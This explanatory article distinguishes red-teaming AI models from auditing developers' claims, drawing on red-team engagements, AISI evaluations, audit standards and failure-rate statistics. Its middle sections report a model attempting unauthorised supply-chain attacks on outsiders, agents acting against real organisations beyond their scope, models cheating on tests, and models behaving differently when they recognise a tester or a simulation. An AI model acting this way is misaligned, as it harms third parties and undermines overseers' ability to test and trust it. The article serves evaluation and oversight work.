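# Red-teaming AI models and auditing AI developers' claims: how the work is divided

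## What are red-teaming and auditing, and why are they confused?

Red-teaming and auditing are two ways of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the company that develops it. A red team attacks or stresses the system to learn how it fails. An auditor checks what the company has said about the system, or about its own conduct, against evidence. Companies do some of this work themselves, but much of the public debate is about outside assessors: research non-profits, specialist firms, government institutes and sometimes lone researchers.

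Suppose a developer releases a model with the statement "our model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon". Red-teamers test whether anybody can get the model to give that help. They ask for it and reword the requests the model refuses until something works or time runs out. Auditors check whether the developer's evidence supports the statement, and they may do this without ever using the model. The developer presumably ran a study before making the statement, so auditors read the study's records to see who the novices were, which version of the model they used, how much assistance counted as help, and whether any awkward result was left out of the published version.

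The person at the keyboard is red-teaming. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The person with the records is doing part of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to assure others that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets applicable standards, or both. A claim here is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false.

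Red-teaming and auditing can produce different results. The developer's statement might be true even though its study was poor, so the red team finds nothing and the auditor finds many problems. Or the company might honestly report a weak test, and a determined attacker gets the forbidden help a week later. But the two jobs also overlap, because if a red team does walk a novice through the task, the statement is false, however good the paperwork was. That overlap explains some of the confusion between the two words, and their history explains much of the rest.

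### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red team units, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth trained officers to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it.

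Computer security adopted the term. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use red teams that played the attacker against classified systems and identified weaknesses that needed fixing. Later security teams also tried to get past a building's locks or trick staff into giving up their passwords.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Nine months later, the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, contestants had to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem, for example, or to reveal a (fake) credit card number.

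They did this by typing prompts. Some experts cited by CSET thought this was closer to ordinary stress-testing of software than to the work of a security red team, which emulates a real attack on a network. A definition based on prompts also leaves out other attacks, such as stealing the model or poisoning its training data. Red-teaming began as a way to question a plan, including whether to go ahead with it at all, and Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies now apply it to systems they have already built. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, concedes that the field has no coherent theory. It infers from existing practice that the main aim is "coverage", a view of all the ways a system could do harm.

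### Two ancestors of the AI audit

Auditing has a more awkward history than red-teaming. Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023) advises AI auditors to learn from financial accounting, safety engineering and the social sciences, but accounting and social science use the word "audit" in nearly opposite ways.

In accounting, managers prepare the company's accounts and an outside accountant checks them against the books. Investors who will never see the books can then rely on the accounts with some degree of confidence, which auditors call assurance. The public tends to expect more assurance than auditors offer, a difference that Brundage and colleagues call the "expectations gap". Many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, though the auditor's mandate is narrower. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* says that audits of algorithms could change technology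 as financial audits changed business in the twentieth century. One benefit it lists is that officials and journalists could verify what companies state about their algorithms.

Social scientists have meant something else by "audit" since the 1950s. According to *Auditing of AI*, their audit studies look for behaviour that is hard to detect, such as racial discrimination. In one classic design, described in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023), researchers send fictional CVs to employers and record the replies. This kind of audit has more in common with red-teaming than with financial auditing. The employer has made no claim and hands over no records, and the researcher creates the evidence by provoking a response. Activist researchers were often openly adversarial in doing this.

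Researchers began applying this method to online algorithms in about 2013 and kept its name. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) observes that it had become common to call any empirical investigation of an algorithm an audit, whatever its method or question. Others doubted that AI auditing existed yet. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, called it "sort of an aspirational category" in an interview quoted in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022).

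So "audit" already covered both testing and checking before anyone applied it to the developers of large language models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose member firms develop such models, uses the broader phrase "third-party assessments" and says their purpose is to confirm "evaluations or claims". That wording is safe, but a reader can't tell from it which of the two a given assessor has confirmed.

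### Fact generation and evidence analysis

In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, distinguished "fact generation" from "evidence analysis", without relying on the terms "red-teaming" and "auditing". He sorted thirteen projects, a few of which are only proposals, by which of his two categories they involve.

His category of fact generation includes the tests of dangerous capabilities that METR, a research non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute run on new models. It also includes red-teaming of the classifiers meant to block misuse, and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a company's computer systems. Another example is the US government's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each of these projects produced, or would produce, new observations.

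His examples of evidence analysis start from facts that somebody, often the company, already has. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its conclusion was that a model was unable to scheme, which roughly means to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies against one another, and the non-profit SaferAI rates how mature their risk management is.

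METR appears under both red-teaming and auditing because Shlegeris classifies individual pieces of work, and one organisation can do both kinds. He counts one METR project, its Frontier Risk Report, as both.

Red-teaming is only one kind of fact generation. Measuring how well a model answers biology questions also generates a fact, but doesn't involve attacking the model. Similarly, checking a developer's claim is only one kind of evidence analysis. The AI Safety Index produces its own scores, whereas METR's review of the sabotage report responds to a document the company wrote. Shlegeris records this difference in a separate column labelled "reviewer vs producer".

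He finds it "pretty weird" that widely cited papers so often conflate fact generation with evidence analysis, because the two plausibly require very different skills, and he doubts that one organisation should do both. He names *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* and *Frontier AI Auditing* among these papers.

### Why one definition of "audit" takes in both jobs

Brundage and colleagues deliberately grouped red-teaming and auditing together. Their paper has a section on terminology and a long glossary, and four of the terms build on each other.

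Verification means checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as whether a training run used as much computing power as the company reported, or whether a safeguard works as well as the company said. Evaluation means any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Assessment covers any work that involves verification, evaluation or both, however informal. An audit is a systematic assessment meant to give assurance to others.

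"Frontier AI auditing" is narrower still. It applies to developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. The auditor must verify the developer's safety and security claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". A red team with access only to the public chatbot can therefore carry out an assessment but not a frontier AI audit.

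Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, because an auditor who only verified claims would be limited to what the company had chosen to claim and the tests it had chosen to run. They also argue that testing the model alone would miss harm from stolen model weights, systems the company uses only internally, or poor management decisions. They call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about a whole organisation from one component. They therefore ask auditors to cover four areas: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. In each area, auditors would check what the company says and judge what it does against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The paper also proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how little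 an audit takes on trust from the company.

This definition is reasonable, but Shlegeris is still right that it covers two unlike activities. Part of the disagreement is only about terms, because Shlegeris classifies work by where the facts come from, while Brundage and colleagues classify it by whether its purpose is to measure something or to confirm something. If an assessor repeats the developer's novice study to see whether the published score holds up, Brundage and colleagues would call that verification, even though it generates a new fact. An assessor who grades companies on their published safety policies is doing evaluation in their sense, but generates no test results. Anyone who treats "evaluation" as another name for red-teaming, and "verification" as another name for reading documents, will therefore misread both sides. The definition also doesn't require a single organisation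 to do everything, since the paper allows for subcontractors and consortia of auditors.

### Scope and independence

Miranda Bogen (2025) takes a different approach to the confusion in *Assessing AI*, placing each activity on two scales instead of relying on its name. Bogen started the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, where one of the first questions people asked her was what an audit is.

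The first scale is scope, meaning how broad a question the assessor asks. It has four steps, and the right-hand column below applies each to the imaginary statement about novices and biological weapons.

| Scope | What the assessor looks for | Applied to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Any harm, with no fixed list | People of varied backgrounds use the model freely and report whatever worries them |
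| Structured | The harms in a set taxonomy | Testers work through weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and so on |
| Focused | One harm, in depth and by several methods | Specialists study how a novice would really use the model, and where it would help |
| Specific | One measurement against a set standard | A checker confirms whether novices with the model stayed below a stated score |

The second scale is independence. The teams that build the system are at the low end. People with little stake in the result are in the middle, and they may be the company's internal auditors or an outside firm whose contract limits what it can publish and when. Outsiders at the high end may have no contract with the company, and nobody can stop them from asking a question or publishing the answer. But they get less access, because a company has little reason to open its systems to them, and they may be unable to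 tell whether the data they do get is accurate.

Both red-teaming and auditing vary in scope, from exploratory to specific, and in independence. When a company's own staff test a model before release for anything that goes wrong, the work is exploratory and low in independence. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits that measure one particular kind of bias in automated hiring tools. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, classifies those audits as specific in scope, with medium to high independence. She argues that they make employers' tools comparable but are poorly suited to detecting a form of discrimination that the metric does not capture.

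Even within red-teaming, the right testers depend on the aim. To discover unforeseen harms, Bogen recommends a broad and varied group who can test freely in realistic conditions. Specialists will probably do better at finding out whether a particular safeguard holds, perhaps with an agreed protocol and a definition of failure. People who call for audits also have different aims. Some want companies to show voluntarily that they meet a standard, and others want a record that a regulator could act on.

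Bogen worries that when the terms are vague, a company can claim in good faith to be following a rule on red-teaming or auditing without anyone having examined the risk that prompted the rule. She warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". CSET similarly told regulators in 2023 that if they treat red-teaming as a synonym for AI testing in general, any requirement they write will be wide open to interpretation. If a law asked only for "red-teaming", the developer in the example could satisfy it with an afternoon of prompting by its own staff or with three months of attacks by outside specialists, and in neither case would anyone have to open the records of the novice study.

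## What does a red team do, and what can its results show?

A red team goes through much the same steps whether it spends an afternoon or three months on a model. The testers decide whom to imitate and what harm to look for. They agree with the developer on what they may test, get access, attack the model, score the results and write them up. The developer fixes what it can, and the testers try again. Every step involves choices, and a reader who doesn't know what they were can easily misread the result.

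### From threat model to retest

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what means and to what end. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the threat model of Microsoft's AI red team, which has existed since 2018. This threat model has five parts: the system under test, the actor whom the testers imitate, the methods they use, the weakness that lets those methods work, and the impact. For an assistant that summarises a person's email, the actor might be a scammer who wants a malicious link to appear in the summary, and the impact might be stolen data. Microsoft's testers also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

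Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start from the impact and work backwards, because a team that starts from its favourite attacks may find failures that would never hurt anyone. The impact depends on what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model with only a rudimentary knowledge of chemistry may not need a weapons test. A model that poses little danger as a creative writing aid poses much more when a hospital uses it to summarise patient records. In the earlier biological weapon example, the actor is a novice, so professional biologists who get a useful answer by asking an expert's question have tested a different threat model.

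Next, the testers and the developer agree on which systems and harms the tests will cover and what is off limits. In May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began to red-team OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the work used OpenAI's own policies to define misuse and continued across several launches.

Limits matter more now that the systems being tested can act on their own. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. It left internet access on because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during the testing.

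A red team's access can range from the public chatbot to the developer's unreleased prototypes. For the biological work, AISI received model versions with some guardrails removed and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off individual defences on request and stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. This made the testing more efficient, but OpenAI points out that a real attacker would not have these advantages. Some of the flaws AISI found would be much harder to find from outside.

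The red team then attacks the model and tries to get it to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. Testers usually cap the computing power a model may spend on a task. AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve, and how fast the best models appear to improve. If a tester stops a model early, the result therefore partly reflects the cap. As Microsoft's products multiplied, its red team found fully manual testing impractical and wrote a tool called PyRIT to automate part of the work.

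Scoring means deciding which results count as failures. A single exercise can produce thousands of pages of transcript, so teams often have another language model grade them and check some of its grades themselves. They also have to watch for cheating, where a model reaches the goal without demonstrating the skill being tested. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for cheating in all the capability evaluations it publishes. To the best of its knowledge it has missed none, but reviewers can only rule out the kinds of cheating they would recognise.

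The testers then write their report, although contract terms may limit how much of it the public sees. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes, to some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. AISI then attacked the strengthened version. The two teams met about once a week from May until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

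The retest is easy to skip because the organisation already has a report and a list of repairs. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and verify that the fix has not caused a new problem. Otherwise, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Testers who leave after handing in their report can't tell whether the repairs worked.

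### What a clean result is worth

If a red team makes a model fail even once, and others can confirm it from the transcript, that proves the failure is possible. It doesn't show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use.

A red-team run without any success shows only that this team found nothing with the access and effort it had. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own tests in a change-log entry added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

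Under certain conditions, statistics can put a number on a clean result. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of producing a failure, and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row produce no failure is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. The usual convention is to take as the upper bound the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has dropped to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

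p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 clean trials, 0.05^(1/300) is about 0.990, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.01, or 1%. At that rate, 100,000 uses of the system would produce about 1,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but 300 trials are too few to distinguish between the two.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
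| 30 | 9.5% | about 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 1 |

The bound also depends on the trials resembling later use. Three hundred attempts with one wording mostly test that wording. When AISI tested whether models disclose that they are AI when asked, the phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variance in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%.

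The bound doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts, because the formula assumes that future uses are random draws from the same pool as the trials. Attackers search for an input that works and use each refusal to adjust their approach. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, 300 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds it can reuse it and send it to others, and it may work nearly every time. A figure like "below 1%, with 95% confidence" can therefore be informative about accidents in ordinary use, but it is a very poor guide to how a system will withstand a determined attack.

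For attacks, reporting how much work a success took is more useful than reporting only whether one occurred. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) first two years of testing. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown this change. The time also depends on the team's skill, so a better team might have needed less.

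### When the testers changed their minds

A red team's conclusions can depend heavily on when it stops testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access in 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and later red-teamed the released version. Its team found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers first judged that other protections in the product would stop anyone from exploiting the flaws, but after further analysis they concluded that the flaws could be exploited.

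The red team produced a working attack that succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI, the flaws could in certain circumstances have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

If CAISI had stopped after its first judgement, it could have reported in good faith that it had found two flaws of no use to an attacker, and users would have been as exposed as before. VentureBeat describes another assessment of the same product, in which FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities. The two teams may have worked on different versions and looked for different things, so their results don't show which team was more skilled. But someone who read only one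 of the reports would have a quite different picture of the product from someone who read only the other.

OpenAI reported the 50% success rate and the one-day repair, and it had an interest in presenting the episode as a success. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security issues, and refers readers to the companies' own posts.

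### Microsoft's eight lessons

Simple attacks devised by hand often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. This is one of eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from the work of Microsoft's red team, which had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. Optimised attacks use a lot of computing power and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Real attackers tend to use whatever is easy, so a red team that tries only academically interesting methods may miss the attacks people actually use.

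They also insist that red-teaming differs from safety benchmarking. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of test items, and someone must define the harm before anyone can write them. Red-teamers can look for harms that nobody has defined yet. As models became more persuasive, Microsoft's testers examined whether a model could talk people into a scam, and built a proof of concept showing that it was feasible. Once a team finds a new category of harm, others can write a benchmark for it.

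Their advice to begin with what a system can do and where people will use it has already come up. The five remaining lessons are:

- Automation helps a team to cover more of the possible risks.
- Human judgement is still crucial.
- Harms such as offensive or illegal content are pervasive but hard to measure.
- Language models amplify existing security risks and add new ones.
- The work of securing an AI system is never complete.

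These are a company's staff's views of its own products, so they are better evidence of what testers find useful than of how safe the products were. The last lesson matters to anyone relying on an old report, because a clean result describes one version of a product at one time, and both the product and the attackers' methods will change.

### Reading a failure rate

People can also read too much into a success. In September 2026 AISI published tests it had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would attack outsiders while working on a hacking exercise. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on, so it harms people who have nothing to do with the exercise.

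The researchers used a language model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In a typical scenario, the model had a hacking challenge to solve, all its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The instructions listed the parts of the network in scope, and the public internet was not among them. Another language model simulated the network by inventing the response to every command. Language models also graded the transcripts, following instructions that the researchers had refined and checked against human review.

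Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The decimals come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which calls these completed attacks. Souly and colleagues more carefully describe this final stage as an attempt, and in some runs the simulated owner of the project blocked the code.

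AISI tested Astra under conditions that differ from public use, so the 29% rate at which it attacked strangers in the tests doesn't show how often the public version would. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this sort of activity, and Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have stopped much of what they saw. The scenarios also imitated real incidents in which models had misbehaved. That was a sensible way to look for a known problem, but most users never put the model in such a situation.

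In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra in early testing, it reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs. The number fell to 4 of 49 when the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In these ten scenarios, Astra also asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The reply is a standard setting in AISI's testing software that many testers would leave unchanged, and it may have affected the result.

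Souly and colleagues consider "simulation awareness" the main limitation. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave the simulation as a reason for going ahead. This may explain part of the gap between Astra and the older models, though they can't say how much. They still find the behaviour concerning, because the model broke the rules of the exercise either way, and sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Another limitation is that some runs used up their budget while the model was stuck at an early stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

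The experiment gives good evidence that Astra, without its outer safeguards, will sometimes take a serious and unauthorised step on its own initiative. It gives much weaker evidence about how often this will happen in practice. Anthropic gives a similar warning about frequency estimates from its own searches for bad behaviour. Its researchers were looking for interesting failures and often adjusted the details to suit the model they were testing, so a lower rate for another model may only mean that they never found the setup most likely to make it fail.

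AISI's next big result came with an even longer list of conditions. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. (With the formula turned round, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.)

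Some of the conditions made the task easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the models' results, so AISI describes its findings as minimum capabilities. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

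### When the model recognises the user

A model's behaviour in a test can depend on who is testing it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, a research organisation that examines AI systems, on how models' behaviour changes with who the user seems to be. Some AI products include the user's email address in the text the model reads, so the model may be able to identify the user before they type anything.

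The researchers made up 280 user identities in four groups of 70. One group consisted of famous people in AI, many of them safety researchers. The second had the same employers but invented names, to separate the effect of the person from that of the workplace. The third was made up of celebrities from other fields, and the fourth of ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline. Through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, each "user" gave Claude models four kinds of task:

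- predict what it would do in an ethical dilemma;
- estimate its chance of solving a hard problem;
- grade another answer;
- respond to a request that might or might not be harmful.

None of the tasks had anything to do with who was asking.

On average the effects were small. With famous AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused famous AI people about as often as ordinary users.

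The differences between individuals were much larger than the averages. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predicted behaviour fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious and 8.1 points more likely to give substantive help. With Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to be suspicious. Only 23 of the 280 identities were safety researchers, but they accounted for eight of the ten largest effects.

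Other models showed the pattern too. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when the user appeared to be Askell, and the drop was statistically significant for 16 of them. But when Zhong and colleagues repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, different people produced the largest effects and Askell came 45th. One model's results for a particular person therefore can't be assumed to hold for another model. Most of these measures concern what a model reports or how it grades, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tested.

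Even so, the study is a problem for testers, because many tests of model behaviour use invented names and companies. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such tests may systematically miss behaviour that depends on a real, important identity. Conversely, a well-known red-teamer who works from an account in her own name may see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees. Reading the model's reasoning won't reliably reveal this. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned a recognisable user in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. A team that suspects this effect can easily check for it by repeating its tests from ordinary accounts and comparing the results.

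### The model and the company around it

Some critics think red-teamers test too little of what matters. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects how the model behaves inside an application, among real users and in a particular organisation. They add that most testing is in English and that most AI experts fail to consider insiders as a threat.

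One proposal is to red-team at two levels. At the "micro" level, testers would attack the model, much as they do now. At the "macro" level, a team with legal, managerial and subject expertise would question the whole project through seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. Before anything is built, this team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what motivates the project. At the design stage, it would ask whether users might rely on the system too much and whether the planned oversight would work.

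Practitioners can answer part of this criticism. Before Majumdar and colleagues published it, Bullwinkel and colleagues had warned that an attack that works on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the surrounding databases, filters and cloud services will miss important weaknesses. Many of Microsoft's operations therefore target the complete product. AISI's work with OpenAI also covered the whole product and found configuration faults that let harmful material pass without triggering moderation. The two flaws CAISI found were also in a product.

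This is a good reply to the charge that red-teamers look only at models, but it doesn't answer the complaint about organisations, because Microsoft still uses "system" to mean software. A team can attack a complete product for months without learning whether managers read the last report, or who decided that a known weakness was acceptable. If Shlegeris is right about the difference in skills, such questions may not belong in a red team's job. But somebody has to investigate them by reading meeting minutes and internal emails and interviewing staff, because prompting the product won't reveal the answers.

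## How does an auditor check a developer's claim?

An auditor takes a developer's claim and works out what would have to be true for it to be accurate. The auditor then gathers evidence on each point, weighs it, and states a conclusion and its limits. Accounting standards describe most of the steps an AI auditor needs.

The closest existing standard for checking these claims is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers assurance on subjects other than a company's past financial results. The board didn't write it with AI in mind, but the procedure applies quite well to claims about AI.

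In an invented example, a developer launches a model and announces, "Before release we tested the final model, with safeguards removed and our best elicitation, and it stayed below our threshold." The test consisted of 200 tasks in planning laboratory work, each run ten times. The threshold was success in 50% of the 2,000 runs, and the developer reports 41%.

### Fixing the wording and the criteria

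Nearly every phrase in this claim is ambiguous. The "final model" could be the exact model customers now use, or the last version before a few more days of training. "Safeguards removed" could mean that the testers switched off the filters around the model, or that they also used a version the company hadn't trained to refuse. "Release" could mean the public launch or an earlier preview for selected customers. The auditors should get the company to settle on one meaning for each phrase, in writing, before they look at any evidence, so that the company can't later pick the meaning that fits the evidence.

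The auditors also need criteria, the benchmarks against which they judge the claim. The IAASB wants criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to the people who will use the report. Suitable criteria are easy to find for most of the invented claim, but not for "our best elicitation". That phrase would be literally true even if an inexperienced team tried its best and did poorly, but readers will take it to mean that the testers tried hard enough to find out roughly what the model can do. The auditors might therefore propose the stricter criterion that the company used the methods specialists knew at the time, with a budget a capable attacker could afford. If the company won't agree to any suitable criterion, the auditors should leave elicitation out of the audit and tell readers they have done so.

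The auditor then assesses materiality, which means judging which errors are big enough to matter to the people relying on the claim. A wrong date on one test log probably isn't material, but an error that hid a true score of 51% certainly is. The IAASB also counts omissions as misstatements, so the 41% could be calculated correctly and still be misleading if the company left out a second series of runs that scored 55%.

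If a client wants to restrict what auditors can see so much that they couldn't reach any conclusion, the IAASB forbids them to accept the job as an assurance engagement, unless a law requires them to. A developer that refused to show any test logs could still hire consultants to write about its testing, but the consultants couldn't claim to have followed the IAASB's standard.

### What would have to be true

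With the wording settled, the auditors can split the claim into five conditions:

- The model in the tests was the model that the company released.
- The safeguards were off during the tests.
- The company fixed the 50% threshold before it saw any results.
- The 41% covers all the relevant runs.
- The elicitation was good enough to show roughly the most the model can do.

The evidence for each condition is in a different place, and the company may well meet four of them and fail the fifth. A single verdict on the whole claim would not show which conditions the company met. The IAASB allows auditors to give a separate conclusion on each aspect of a statement, with different degrees of assurance.

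### Why some evidence deserves more trust

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies that sell shares to the public in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* sets out the main kinds of audit evidence. The table below applies these categories to the invented claim.

| Kind of evidence | Use in this audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read test logs, settings and dated drafts of the threshold | The company made most of these records |
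| Inquiry | Interview the engineers who ran the tests | People may be mistaken or guarded |
| Observation | Watch the team run a test | It covers one occasion, and people may act differently when watched |
| Confirmation | Ask the company's cloud provider to state in writing how much computing power it supplied | The provider knows only part of the story |
| Recalculation | Work out the 41% again from the individual scores | Wrong scores produce the same wrong total |
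| Reperformance | Run some of the tests again | The new run repeats any flaw in the test's design |
| Analytical procedures | Compare the computing bill with what 2,000 runs should need | A discrepancy still needs an explanation |

As a general rule, the PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is also more reliable than evidence that reaches them through somebody else, and originals are more reliable than copies. A letter that the cloud provider sends straight to the auditors is therefore better evidence than the same letter forwarded by the developer, who could have altered it.

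Auditors have to use the company's own records, but they need to check that the records are accurate and complete, or check the controls that keep them so. A test log that the system writes automatically and testers can't edit deserves much more trust than a spreadsheet somebody filled in afterwards. Quantity doesn't make up for poor quality. If ten engineers repeat what their manager told them about the safeguards, the auditors have roughly one piece of evidence.

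For the PCAOB, asking staff is never enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control works. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons employees hold back: fear of retaliation, the wish to protect their pay, confidentiality agreements, and the worry that an admission could make the company liable in court. Some may also think that speaking up won't change anything. The paper suggests protecting whistleblowers and holding private interviews in which staff have good reason to believe they will stay anonymous. Interviews are still worth having, because employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems that they haven't told their own senior managers.

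The auditors must also ask the company's management for a signed statement that it has given them all the relevant information it knows of. The statement is weak evidence about the tests. But if management refuses to sign, or the auditors have good reason to doubt the signatories, the IAASB requires the auditors to reconsider the integrity of the people involved and how far to trust everything else they have said.

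### What the records can settle

Auditors can check the version by comparing the model file named in the test logs with the one now serving customers. Engineers commonly identify a file by its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents, which changes if the file is altered. If the auditors compute both hashes themselves and the hashes match, the company tested the model it released. The auditors should also record the set-up, including the instructions, tools and filters attached to the model, because the same file can behave quite differently in another product.

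To check the safeguards, an auditor can look at the settings of each run, which show which filters were on, and at the transcripts, which show whether the model refused any tasks. If it refused a third of them, some safeguard was still working, probably one the company had trained into the model, and the 41% partly measures the model's willingness rather than its ability.

To check when the threshold was set, the auditors look for a version of the document that contains the 50% figure and predates the first test result. A policy the company had already published, with a copy in an outside archive, is the best evidence. An internal document is weaker evidence if the safety team could change its date. Emails and minutes also matter because they might show that the threshold was 40% until the week the first scores came in.

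The auditors could check all 2,000 records to find out whether the reported runs are accurate, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose they trace 59 randomly chosen records to the original logs, checking the model version, safeguard settings and score, and find no exceptions. The formula that bounds a model's failure rate after a series of clean trials also applies to records. It gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or about 4.95%, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the records contain an exception. With 58 records, the bound would be just above 5%.

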